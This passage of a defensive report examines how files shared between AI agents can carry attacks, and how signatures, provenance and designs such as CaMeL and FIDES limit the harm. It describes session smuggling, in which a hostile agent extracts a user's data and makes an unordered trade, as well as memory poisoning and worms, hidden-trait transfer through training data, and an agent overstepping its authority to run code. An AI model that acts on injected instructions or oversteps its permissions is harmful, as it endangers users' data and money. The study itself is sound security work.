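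An agent can undo the protection that a restricted file format gives. A spreadsheet with a column of comments may be inert in an ordinary program, but a language model with tools may act on the comments when it reads them. To keep the protection, the recipient has to limit both what the file can contain and what the model sees.

### Why text is harder to clear than code

The rules of a programming language determine what each command does, and an analyst can run a suspicious program in a sandbox to see what happens. But no comparable rules determine what a language model will do with a sentence. The same self-spreading text took over Claude Haiku 4.5 but not Sonnet 4.6. B's note about the nightly backup did no harm until B's user asked for more disk space.

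A tester can try only a tiny share of the contexts in which B might read the file. This obstacle is slightly different from the one in Cohen's proof. Producing one output from one fixed context takes a limited amount of computing, so a tester can run the model and check the result. But B may read the file next month, during a task nobody has thought of yet and alongside notes it hasn't written.

Even wording that seems irrelevant can change a model's answer. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a six-sentence story about a walk, followed by an unrelated question about whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. The model had a 6% chance of answering yes, which rose to 99.93% after the researchers paraphrased the story's sentences.

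They found the paraphrases by testing thousands of random combinations and estimating how much each wording changed the log-odds of a yes, which is log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. The effects roughly add up:

log-odds of yes ≈ b + e₁ + e₂ + … + e₆

Here b is a baseline and each e is the effect of the wording chosen for one sentence. Going from 6% to 99.93% raises the log-odds by about 10, or 1.7 per sentence. Together the paraphrases multiplied the odds of a yes by more than 20,000, but each one multiplied them by only about five on average, so a scanner looking for one suspicious sentence would find nothing.

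The method also worked on some commercial models. Switching from one list of animals to another took Claude Sonnet 5 from always denying that it was conscious to always affirming it. Moving the typos around in a story raised GPT-5.6 Terra's chance of answering yes to the moral question from 31% to 87%. However, these were forced choices between two answers, and for the commercial models the researchers picked questions on which the model was not already nearly certain. They also needed thousands of trials with the exact question. Changing an answer under these conditions is much easier than getting an agent to delete a database. But the results show that two texts with the same meaning can have very different effects on a model, so checking what a file means is not enough to predict how a model will respond. Rewording the file may not help either, because early tests suggest that the effects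 can survive changes to the surrounding text.

False statements are a more ordinary problem. No scanner could tell from A's file that the remark about the nightly backup was false of B's server, because checking it required looking at that server. A filter that looks for instructions also tends to miss such a remark, as the classifier in the document-sharing tests usually did.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

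Data can even pass on a trait that no reader can find in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
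2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

*'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that, in the original work, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated numbers, and a student model trained on them chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The researchers also found that harmful tendencies could pass through filtered data in the same way.

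Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The teacher then acquires its trait through a little extra training, which moves its parameters a small distance ε in a direction Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the student's training data change when its parameters change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

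δ = ηε JᵀJΔ

The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is

δ · Δ = ηε ‖JΔ‖²

This cannot be negative, because it is a squared length multiplied by two positive numbers. If it is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. The calculation works even if the data have nothing to do with owls, as long as the change that gave the teacher its trait also affected its number lists, however slightly.

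The transfer also depends on the student and teacher starting from the same model. If they started from different models, the differences between their outputs would mostly have causes other than the trait, and reducing those differences need not move the student towards it. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the base models differed.

The theorem covers only one small training step, and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed the effect through a whole training run in small networks. The teacher had learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, copying three of the teacher's outputs that did not stand for any digit. It then recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% by guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training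 step that pointed towards the trait, the score fell to 10%.

Later studies disagree about when language models show the effect. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M.

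Transfer also occurred without a shared base model, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up preferring the target animal more strongly than any student in a control group, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

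Attacks that use ordinary text can transfer better between models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with a hidden bias in favour of a person, country or religion give short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer in which they could detect the bias, then trained other models on the rest. With Ronald Reagan as the target, the attack succeeded in 96% of tests on Qwen3-14B and 74% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0% after training on clean answers. None of the 11 defences they tested on the data reliably stopped the attack, including a filtering model given an exact description of the attack and a model that rewrote every answer. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected that something was wrong.

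### Training is different from reading

When B reads A's file, the text enters B's context, but B isn't trained on it and its parameters don't change. Cloud and colleagues found that merely showing a model the teacher's data did not pass on the trait, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*. Subliminal learning is therefore a poor way for A to influence B through a shared document. It would matter more if B's owner later used A's files, or B's saved notes, to train a new model.

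In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect that needs no training. They tested every number from 000 to 999 to find those that made a model more likely to name a particular animal. For Qwen2.5-7B, 613 made it more likely to name lions. They then told the first of six agents to love such a number and spread that love. Each agent wrote to the next, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

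On average, the chosen numbers made the first agent 427 times as likely as usual to name a lion, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as likely. But the usual rate must have been below 0.08%, because the strongest number raised the first agent's rate 1,386-fold and no rate can exceed 100%. The sixth agent therefore named a lion in fewer than 1 in 400 answers on average. Talking about random numbers also changed the agents' preferences. By the sixth agent, the chosen numbers had a clearly larger effect than random ones for only three of the ten animals tested.

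The researchers also picked numbers that made a model more or less truthful on a set of questions about common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, the last agent answered 74.2% of the questions correctly after conversations about the "truthful" numbers and 73.8% after conversations about the "deceitful" ones. The difference is probably real but too small to matter in most work.

The influence between these agents was also less hidden than in subliminal learning. Anyone reading the messages would have seen agents praising the number 613, though not the link to lions. The experiment shows that a filter for forbidden topics can miss an influence carried by unrelated text, but not that an agent's own preferences get into its ordinary notes and change whoever reads them.

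### A message from an unknown intelligence

Hippke and Learned (2018) consider an extreme version of this problem in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*. They argue that nobody could make a complex message from another civilisation safe with certainty. People could print a simple picture and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. A message containing long algorithms and technical diagrams would have to be studied on a computer. If the senders had compressed it, the instructions for unpacking it would themselves be a program.

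Suppose the message contains an AI that offers to answer questions. The recipients run the AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. They can learn from it only by talking to it, which lets it influence them. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or promise a guard that it can save his dying daughter. Hippke and Learned reason that an AI with some chance of escaping in every period will eventually escape, so the recipients must either destroy the message or accept the risk.

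This argument is less rigorous than Cohen's because it relies on a judgment about how people would behave. It also assumes that the experiment goes on indefinitely. A 0.1% daily chance of escape grows to about 3% over a month and 97% over ten years, so keepers who destroyed the computer after a month would face only the 3% risk. Also, most shared files cannot bargain with their readers, although the agent that sent one might.

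People can't always destroy the message unread either. Hippke and Learned think they could if it arrived once, in one place, but that nobody could contain it if it kept repeating and amateurs could receive it. Deletion is easier for B, because its owner can have the harness delete A's file before B opens it or the harness loads it as an instruction file, so that none of the text reaches the model. B could still encounter the same contents later in a document from agent C.

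In another respect B is worse off than the astronomers. They can treat plain text, Hippke and Learned's safest kind of message, as technically harmless. It is not safe for B, because prompt injection works through the plain text that a language model reads.

Despite their title, they strongly encourage people to read such a message, because they believe the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. They give no figures for either, and a very small risk could still be too high when the possible loss is human extinction. B has much less at stake and, unlike the astronomers, can ask A for the same information in a simpler format or do the work without A's help.

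### What a clean scan is worth

A clean scan is evidence about a file, and its strength depends on the scanner's error rates. Suppose the scanner catches a share d of hostile files and wrongly flags a share f of good ones. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the file is hostile by

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

In the earlier example, 2% of files are hostile, and the check catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of good files. A clean result then lowers the chance that a file is hostile from 2% to about 0.45%. With the weakened check, which catches only 30% of hostile files, the chance is still about 1.6%. A clean result is no evidence that a file is free of a kind of harm the scanner cannot recognise.

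So B should ask what the scanner was looking for. If a malware scanner passes the script in A's file, the script probably contains no known malware, but B has learned little about any package the script will download later. If a prompt-injection filter passes the notes, B can be somewhat more confident that they contain no obvious instructions to an agent, but no more confident that the backup covers the archive tables.

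The same applies when a format check is conclusive. If A sends a trained fraud detector as a safetensors file, B can be nearly certain that loading it won't run code. But the check doesn't show whether the detector has learned to ignore one company's invoices. A clean scan of its training data wouldn't settle that either, since Draganov and colleagues planted preferences through data that had passed their filters.

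## How can an agent establish who sent a file and whether to believe it?

An agent can often prove who sent a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it is much harder to find out whether the file's claims are true. If agent A had signed its notes on moving the shop's records, the signature would have been valid even though the remark about the nightly backup was wrong for agent B's server.

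An agent that receives a file has four separate questions to answer: who sent it, whether anyone altered it, whether its claims are true, and whether it is safe to act on. A file's claims can be true even when acting on it is unsafe. For example, a note may give the correct command for deleting old tables when the agent's owner has never agreed to delete them.

| Method | Who sent it? | Was it altered? | Are its claims true? | Is it safe to act on? |
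|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes, if B knows whose key it is | Yes | No | No |
| Signed agent card (an agent's description of itself) | Shows who signed the card | Covers only the card | No | No |
| Delegated credential (proof that a principal gave the sender a permission) | Shows whom the sender acts for | No | No | Shows only whether someone authorised the request |
| Remote attestation (a hardware report on the sender's software) | Identifies the software, not the owner | No | No | Can rule out some altered software |
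| Reputation | No | No | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Staked deposit | No | No | Some evidence, if someone can prove a falsehood | Some evidence |
| Provenance for each claim | Names the original source | Shows who reworded it | Helps B judge | Helps B judge |
| Independent confirmation | No | No | Strong evidence for the claims B checks | Removes one risk |

### Digital signatures

To sign files, A needs a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. A's software first computes a hash of the file, a short string that in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, σ. B's software uses the public key to check that σ matches the file it received:

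σ = Sign(private key, H(file))

Verify(public key, σ, H(file)) = 1

The check takes a fraction of a second. Ordinary software should run it before the model reads the file, because a model may skip it, as one did on OpenAI's message board.

Signing only the text leaves some gaps. Someone could take an instruction that A signed for B and send it to another agent, or send it to B again a month later. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with agents that handle healthcare requests, closes these gaps by signing more than the text:

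S = (sender, receiver, message ID, time, nonce, H(text), H(metadata))

Naming the receiver stops anyone from redirecting the message. The time and the nonce, a value the sender uses only once, let the receiver reject old or repeated requests. The signature covers only the metadata the developers chose to include, so the receiver can't use it to detect changes to the rest.

Someone who steals A's private key can sign anything as A until A's owner revokes the key and B learns of it. The thief can also backdate files, so B can't tell which ones came before the theft unless someone else recorded when they appeared. An attacker may not need to steal the key, since a prompt injection could get A to sign a hostile file.

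### Agent cards and the names behind them

A signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed the file, but B also has to know who holds that key. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) offers a partial answer. It is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find one another, hand over tasks and return results, including files. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026, with 1.1 at the release-candidate stage. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026).

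An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a structured file that gives its name, provider, skills, web address and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets providers sign their cards but does not require it. To sign a card, the provider's software leaves out the signature field, puts the rest into a standard form with fixed rules for spacing and field order, and signs the result. The standard form ensures that two copies with the same content produce the same hash. The client rebuilds this form and checks the signature with the provider's public key. The specification forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys.

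A card can include the web address of the key that verifies it, but an impostor could copy a well-known agent's card, change the address that receives tasks, sign the result with a new key and link to that key. The signature would be valid, so B can catch the impostor only by comparing the new key with one it already trusts or by finding out who controls the new key. In *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide, Ghumare (2026) therefore treats verifying the card and trusting the organisation behind the key as separate decisions.

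The Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, can help with the second decision. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* explains that an operator must first prove that it controls a web domain. The agent then gets certificates and an entry in a public log, and a recipient can check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it and that the agent holds the matching key. A's name is useful evidence if it belongs to a domain that B's owner has dealt with for years. B learns very little from a domain registered yesterday, which an attacker can buy for a few dollars.

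Even a card from a known firm may contain false or hostile text. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a signature can show a card is authentic without showing that its claims are true or safe. Those claims can affect which agents get work. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, say their assistant builds a tool from each agent's card, so the agent's description of itself helps decide which questions it receives. The card's signature also does not cover files the agent sends later, which need their own signatures.

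### Permission to ask

A delegated credential is a statement from a principal, usually signed, that an agent may do certain things for a certain time. For example, the shop's owner could give A a credential to read order records until Friday. Before sending A the records, B would check who issued the credential, whether it had expired and whether it covered the request.

Credentials would have helped when an OpenAI agent took a peer's "GO" as authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A credential from Hugging Face would have shown that the company had agreed to this, but no agent had one.

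A2A alone does not settle these questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a receiving agent can authenticate the requester but can't tell whether the requester has the legal authority to make the request. Eon's engineers found no standard place in A2A to record which person was asking, so they put the user's identity in a session label, which works because Eon controls both agents. A newer protocol, x401, lets an online service ask for proof of who authorised an agent's actions, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

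Credentials can leak when several agents work in a chain. If A asks B for help, B asks C, and A's credential travels with the messages, B and C can both read it. The A2A specification therefore recommends sending credentials through a separate secure channel, or binding each one to the agent that requested it so that other agents can't use a copy. The owner also has to choose permissions carefully and renew them. A broad credential saves effort, but it authorizes actions that could do a lot of damage if the agent is misled.

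### Checking the sender's software

B may want to know what software A is running, since A's operator could claim to use a safe harness while running an altered one. In remote attestation, B sends A's computer a one-time value (a nonce). A protected part of the computer's processor hashes the loaded program, then signs the hash and the nonce with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. B compares the hash with the hashes of versions it accepts. The nonce stops A from replaying an old report.

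This requires A to have suitable hardware and B to keep its list of accepted versions up to date. If A's harness calls a model on another company's servers, a report on the harness does not cover the model. An attacker who finds a flaw in the chip may be able to forge reports.

A poisoned memory is a more ordinary problem. Agent A could run exactly the harness and model it claims to and pass the check, even with a false note in its memory file, because the hash doesn't cover that file. Including the file in the hash would reveal that it had changed, but an agent's memory also changes in normal use, so a change wouldn't show that the memory had been poisoned.

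### Reputation and deposits

Reputation systems let recipients rate a sender so that others can learn from their experience. ERC-8004, which launched in January 2026, does this for agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to 13 May, covering more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

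| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose scores these reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

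ERC-8004 forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Requiring proof of payment with each rating would make this more expensive, though an owner could pay their own agent and keep the money. An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good record that someone else earned.

Even honest ratings would be a poor guide to shared memories. A false memory may do no harm until weeks after the recipient has given A a good score, and the recipient may never trace the harm to A. Also, some of ERC-8004's ratings measure how often an agent is online, which has no bearing on whether its notes are true.

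A staked deposit, which the sender loses if the file proves harmful, costs more to fake. Suppose an attacker gains G from each of n recipients and has a chance q of losing a deposit D. The attack loses money on average only if

qD > nG, or D > nG/q

If G is $50 and q is one half, a deposit of just over $100 deters an attack on a single recipient. Deterring an attacker who sends the same file to 1,000 recipients would take a deposit of more than $100,000. An honest sender would then have to tie up that much money too. If judges wrongly took deposits from one honest sender in 1,000, those mistakes would have an expected cost of $100 per file.

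Before the sender gets its money back, somebody also has to decide whether the file caused the harm. This is easier for a script that steals passwords than for a remark that was true of one server and false of another. ERC-8004 provides for validators who put up a stake and rerun an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of that part. Rerunning the work would also miss some problems, since the same model with the same poisoned memory might well give the same answer.

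Several of these methods work only if an agent has a stable identity to which its record can be attached. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that this identity should tie together the agent's operator, software version, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. That would make it harder to escape a bad record by changing names, as long as others can find the person or firm that operates the agent.

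### When the sender is known and still hostile

In 2025, Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated an attack called agent session smuggling. It exploits an A2A agent's ability to ask its client questions before completing a task. A travel agent, for instance, might ask for the date of a flight. *A2ABreak* (2026) notes that this exchange can repeat without limit.

The researchers built a financial assistant that had access to a user's investments, and a malicious research assistant that supplied market news. In the first demonstration, the user asked for news and the financial assistant passed on the request. The research assistant replied with harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but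 the user of an ordinary chat product would probably have seen only the news.

In the second demonstration, the research assistant added instructions while handling the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. The research assistant also delivered the news summary, so the job appeared to have gone normally.

The financial assistant had correctly identified the research assistant, and if the research assistant had signed its card and every message, the signatures would all have been valid. Unit 42 recommends signed cards because they prevent impersonation, but acknowledges that they do not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. It also suggests comparing each message with the user's original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts. This would probably catch an instruction to buy shares during a request for news, but it might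 miss a question about the user's investments, which could seem relevant to choosing the news.

Unit 42 reports two successful demonstrations but no success rates, and says it had not seen criminals use the attack. It does not consider the attack a flaw in A2A, since any system in which agents hold long conversations and trust each other could have the same problem.

Hostile content can also come from insiders. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent with a bad goal can pass it to a well-aligned successor through its own authentic notes, so a valid signature doesn't prove good intent.

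### How a falsehood acquires a better name

Suppose agent C writes in its notes that a supplier called Marlow has changed its bank account. The claim is false, and the new account belongs to a thief. Agent B copies the line into its notes without recording where it came from. Agent A then summarises B's notes for a handover, includes the new account number and signs the summary. Agent D, which pays the shop's bills, receives the summary.

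D checks the signature, which is valid. D also knows A's owner, and A's summaries have been reliable for a year. D would never have accepted payment details from C, but it accepts them from A and pays Marlow's next invoice into the thief's account.

A did nothing dishonest. Its signature proves that A produced the summary, but D took the signature to mean that A vouched for everything in it. A's good record is evidence that it summarises accurately, which it did here, but nobody had checked C's claim about Marlow.

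Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, uses the term trust laundering for mixing untrusted data with trusted data so that the untrusted data passes as normal input. Habler argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that agents that share memories also transfer trust, so one agent inherits another's hidden faults. Habler cites MemoryTrap, a now-fixed attack on Claude Code's memory that Cisco disclosed. A single poisoned entry could spread to other sessions, other users and the helper agents that Claude Code starts.

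A simple calculation shows how far D's confidence can exceed the evidence. Let r be the chance that C's claim is true, and let f₁ and f₂ be the chances that B and A pass it on accurately. Ignoring the rare copying error that turns a false claim into a true one, the chance that D receives a true claim is

r × f₁ × f₂

If r is 60% and B and A are each 98% accurate, the result is about 58%. D might assume it is 98%, because A is usually that accurate. Careful copying can at best preserve the reliability of C's claim.

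The error gets worse if D counts copies of a claim as independent reports. Suppose D initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Marlow has changed its account. An agent with its own information would report a change 90% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it had not, so each independent report multiplies the odds by nine. One report raises the probability from 10% to 50%, and three independent reports raise it to nearly 99%. But if A, B and another agent all got the claim from C, their three validly signed reports count as only one, and D should still put the probability at 50%.

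### Tracing and checking each claim

D would learn only that A wrote the file if provenance were recorded for the whole file. D needs a record of each claim's original source, how that source knew it, when the claim was true, and who has copied or reworded it since. For the claim about the bank account, the record would show that it came from C, that C gave no evidence, and that neither B nor A had checked it. D could then judge the claim by C's reliability. If someone later found that C was compromised, D could search its memory for everything else that came from C.

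If each agent signs its step and keeps the earlier versions, agent D can compare A's wording with C's and notice a missing "probably". But C can sign a lie, and B can leave C out and present the claim as its own. Keeping the record outside the model's control would stop B from dropping the source by accident.

A2A allows such records but does not require them. An example extension in its specification attaches sources to a climate summary, with each source's title, address and relevant passage. Eon's engineers wrote their own extension because A2A's answers did not include enough provenance for a second person to check them.

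An agent can settle questions that provenance leaves open by checking with an independent source. D could ring Marlow on the number in last year's contract, but shouldn't use a number from A's summary, because the thief may have supplied that too. Asking another agent helps only if that agent has a separate source. Two agents that read the same poisoned page will agree with each other, and two that run on the same model may be fooled by the same trick.

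Checking claims takes time, and some claims about past events cannot be checked. D can limit the work by checking only the claims its next action depends on. A's summary might contain a hundred claims, but before paying Marlow, D needs to confirm the account number and confirm that its own principals have approved the payment.

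## Which system designs limit the harm of a bad file?

An owner can limit the harm a bad file does without detecting that it is bad. In the strongest designs, ordinary software outside the model restricts what an agent can do after it has read something from an untrusted source. Weaker designs rely on a model to set those restrictions, and an attacker may be able to mislead it. In both kinds of design, restrictions can be applied before the agent reads the file, while it reads, before it stores anything, or before it acts.

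### Before the agent reads the file

The oldest protections don't depend on what the file contains. Under the principle of least privilege, an owner gives an agent only the access its task requires. If agent B is only collecting advice on how to move the shop's records, it doesn't need permission to delete tables. A sandbox keeps a script away from the rest of the machine, and a list of allowed network destinations stops the script, or a misled model, from sending data anywhere else. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it uses software to cap the refunds.

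These limits are coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a company permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make an agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) notes that a list of approved websites can't allow one operation on a site while blocking another. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. When Zha and Wang tested their worm under four permission settings, only the tightest stopped it from both persisting and spreading, and that setting also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

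The owner can also prevent the agent from changing some files. Zha and Wang propose sealing the instruction files that set an agent's identity and policies, so that only a signed update from an administrator can change them. A seal would have kept the mind viruses out of SOUL.md, where most infected agents saved them.

### Separating planning from reading

An agent often has to read a stranger's file and do something important in the same task. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) handles this by dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

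1. A planning model receives the user's request and no outside material. It writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
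4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks these records and allows or denies the call.

For example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm. The program reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the message. If somebody has posted an instruction in the channel to delete the user's files, the planning model never sees it, and the program has no step that deletes anything. But somebody could post a false address for Bob. The quarantined model would return that address, and the program would send the message to it unless a policy forbids sending messages to addresses found in the channel.

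*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of protection control flow integrity and the second data flow security. Separating the two models guarantees only the first. The researchers adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and found that an attacker could steer such an agent using steps already in its plan. The plan included closing any cookie notice, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. A policy could not check the clicks because a click has no fixed meaning, and the cross-checks the researchers tried instead did not reliably stop the attack.

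CaMeL is better suited to tools with clear functions, such as one that sends email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents, while completing a comparable share of tasks.

### Tracking trust through a computation

FIDES, a Microsoft design, also uses a quarantined model, but its planner chooses one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how it labels every piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything that draws on several inputs takes the least trusted of their labels:

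T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

A second label lists who may read the data. If the owner and the accountant may read the order records, and the owner and agent A may read the migration notes, then only the owner may read a report based on both:

{owner, accountant} ∩ {owner, A} = {owner}

Software checks two rules before a tool call. First, for a consequential action, such as a payment, both the decision to act and the details of the action must have the label T. An owner can relax this rule for some details, such as the body of a message. Second, data may be sent through a channel only if everyone who would receive it is on the data's list of readers.

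Under these rules, reading one stranger's email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have the quarantined model process it and put the result in a new variable, also labeled U. When the planning model needs information from a text to choose the next step, it can have the quarantined model return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may allow the agent to act on a yes-or-no answer because it can't contain an instruction.

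### One file in such a system

Suppose B's harness works like FIDES, and B's user asks B to read A's notes and send a summary to the firm's database manager. The harness labels the file U and gives the planning model only a variable name. The planning model has the quarantined model summarise the file, then sends the summary to the manager without seeing it. The manager's address came from the user, so its label is T, and B's policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message to a colleague.

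The table shows what else the file could lead B to do, assuming the owner's policy counts running code, editing instruction files and deleting tables as consequential.

| Possible action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the installation script | Blocked | The script has the label U |
| Send status reports to the outside address | Blocked | The address has the label U, and its owner is not an authorised reader |
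| Copy the file's text into AGENTS.md | Blocked | The text has the label U |
| Tell the manager that the backup covers the archive tables | Allowed | The claim is part of the message body |
| Delete the tables because the file says the backup covers them | Depends on the policy | The planning model needs only a yes or no from the file |

The last action is the hardest to handle. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, but it can still be false. If the policy lets B act on such answers, B could still lose its archive tables because of A's mistaken remark. If the policy forbids acting on them, B can't act on the file even when the file is right.

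The protection also depends on keeping the labels. If B saves the summary without its label, next Monday's session will treat it as B's own knowledge. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the source attached when an agent summarises its memories, and checking that source again before the agent acts. *MemLineage* (2026) blocks sensitive actions if their justification traces back to an untrusted memory.

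### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. The table's last column is the average over the benchmark's four settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
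| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks but made the system less useful. Hiding untrusted data in variables restored some of that usefulness. Stronger models use the variables better. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

The zeros depend on accurate labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but an owner doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from. They also didn't count attacks that changed the wording of a text without leaking anything or altering which tools the agent called, so a false sentence in B's summary would not have counted.

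Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these on purpose, even when the file contains no attack. B would have the same difficulty if its user wanted it to carry out A's migration notes step by step. Someone would have to approve the steps or rewrite them as the user's own request.

Protection reduces task completion more for screen-based agents. Of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, Foerster and colleagues' CaMeL version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planning model at every step.

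### Before anything enters memory

Zha and Wang's defence against worms keeps two memory stores. Summaries, tool results and the agent's own notes go into a candidate store, which the harness never loads automatically. An entry c moves to the trusted store only if it passes every part of a fixed test:

Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

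In one design, the harness accepts a memory entry only if it fits a set form, comes from an allowed source and has an allowed scope. The entry's authority and lifetime must also stay within set limits. The harness rejects commands, tool permissions and free-form instructions about the future because the form has no field for them. The model can propose an entry but can't approve it. When the harness later loads the entry, it shows the model only the approved fields, not the original text. The agent's permission to write to notes for a current task is a lease that expires after a set period.

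Zha and Wang prove that under this system a worm cannot write itself to a file, return to the agent's context and then take a high-risk action. The proof assumes that the harness controls every such read and action, keeps its labels between sessions, starts from files known to be clean, and never lets the model remove a label. They tested the defence on one framework and report that it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated, but they do not say how many trials they ran. They acknowledge that an agent can record less in typed entries than in ordinary notes.

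*PerMIT* (2026) describes a system in which an untrusted entry can become trusted only after the system displays it and receives confirmation. The system then saves an exact copy of the displayed text as a new entry and leaves the original marked as untrusted.

Other defences have a model judge each entry. Sunil and colleagues tried this with their health-record agent, using a guard that scored entries from 0 to 1 and stored only those with high scores. When GPT-4o-mini was both agent and guard, the guard scored 23 entries, none above 0.4, and rejected them all, including the harmless ones, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the guard stored 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score, so a stricter threshold could not have separated the poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones.

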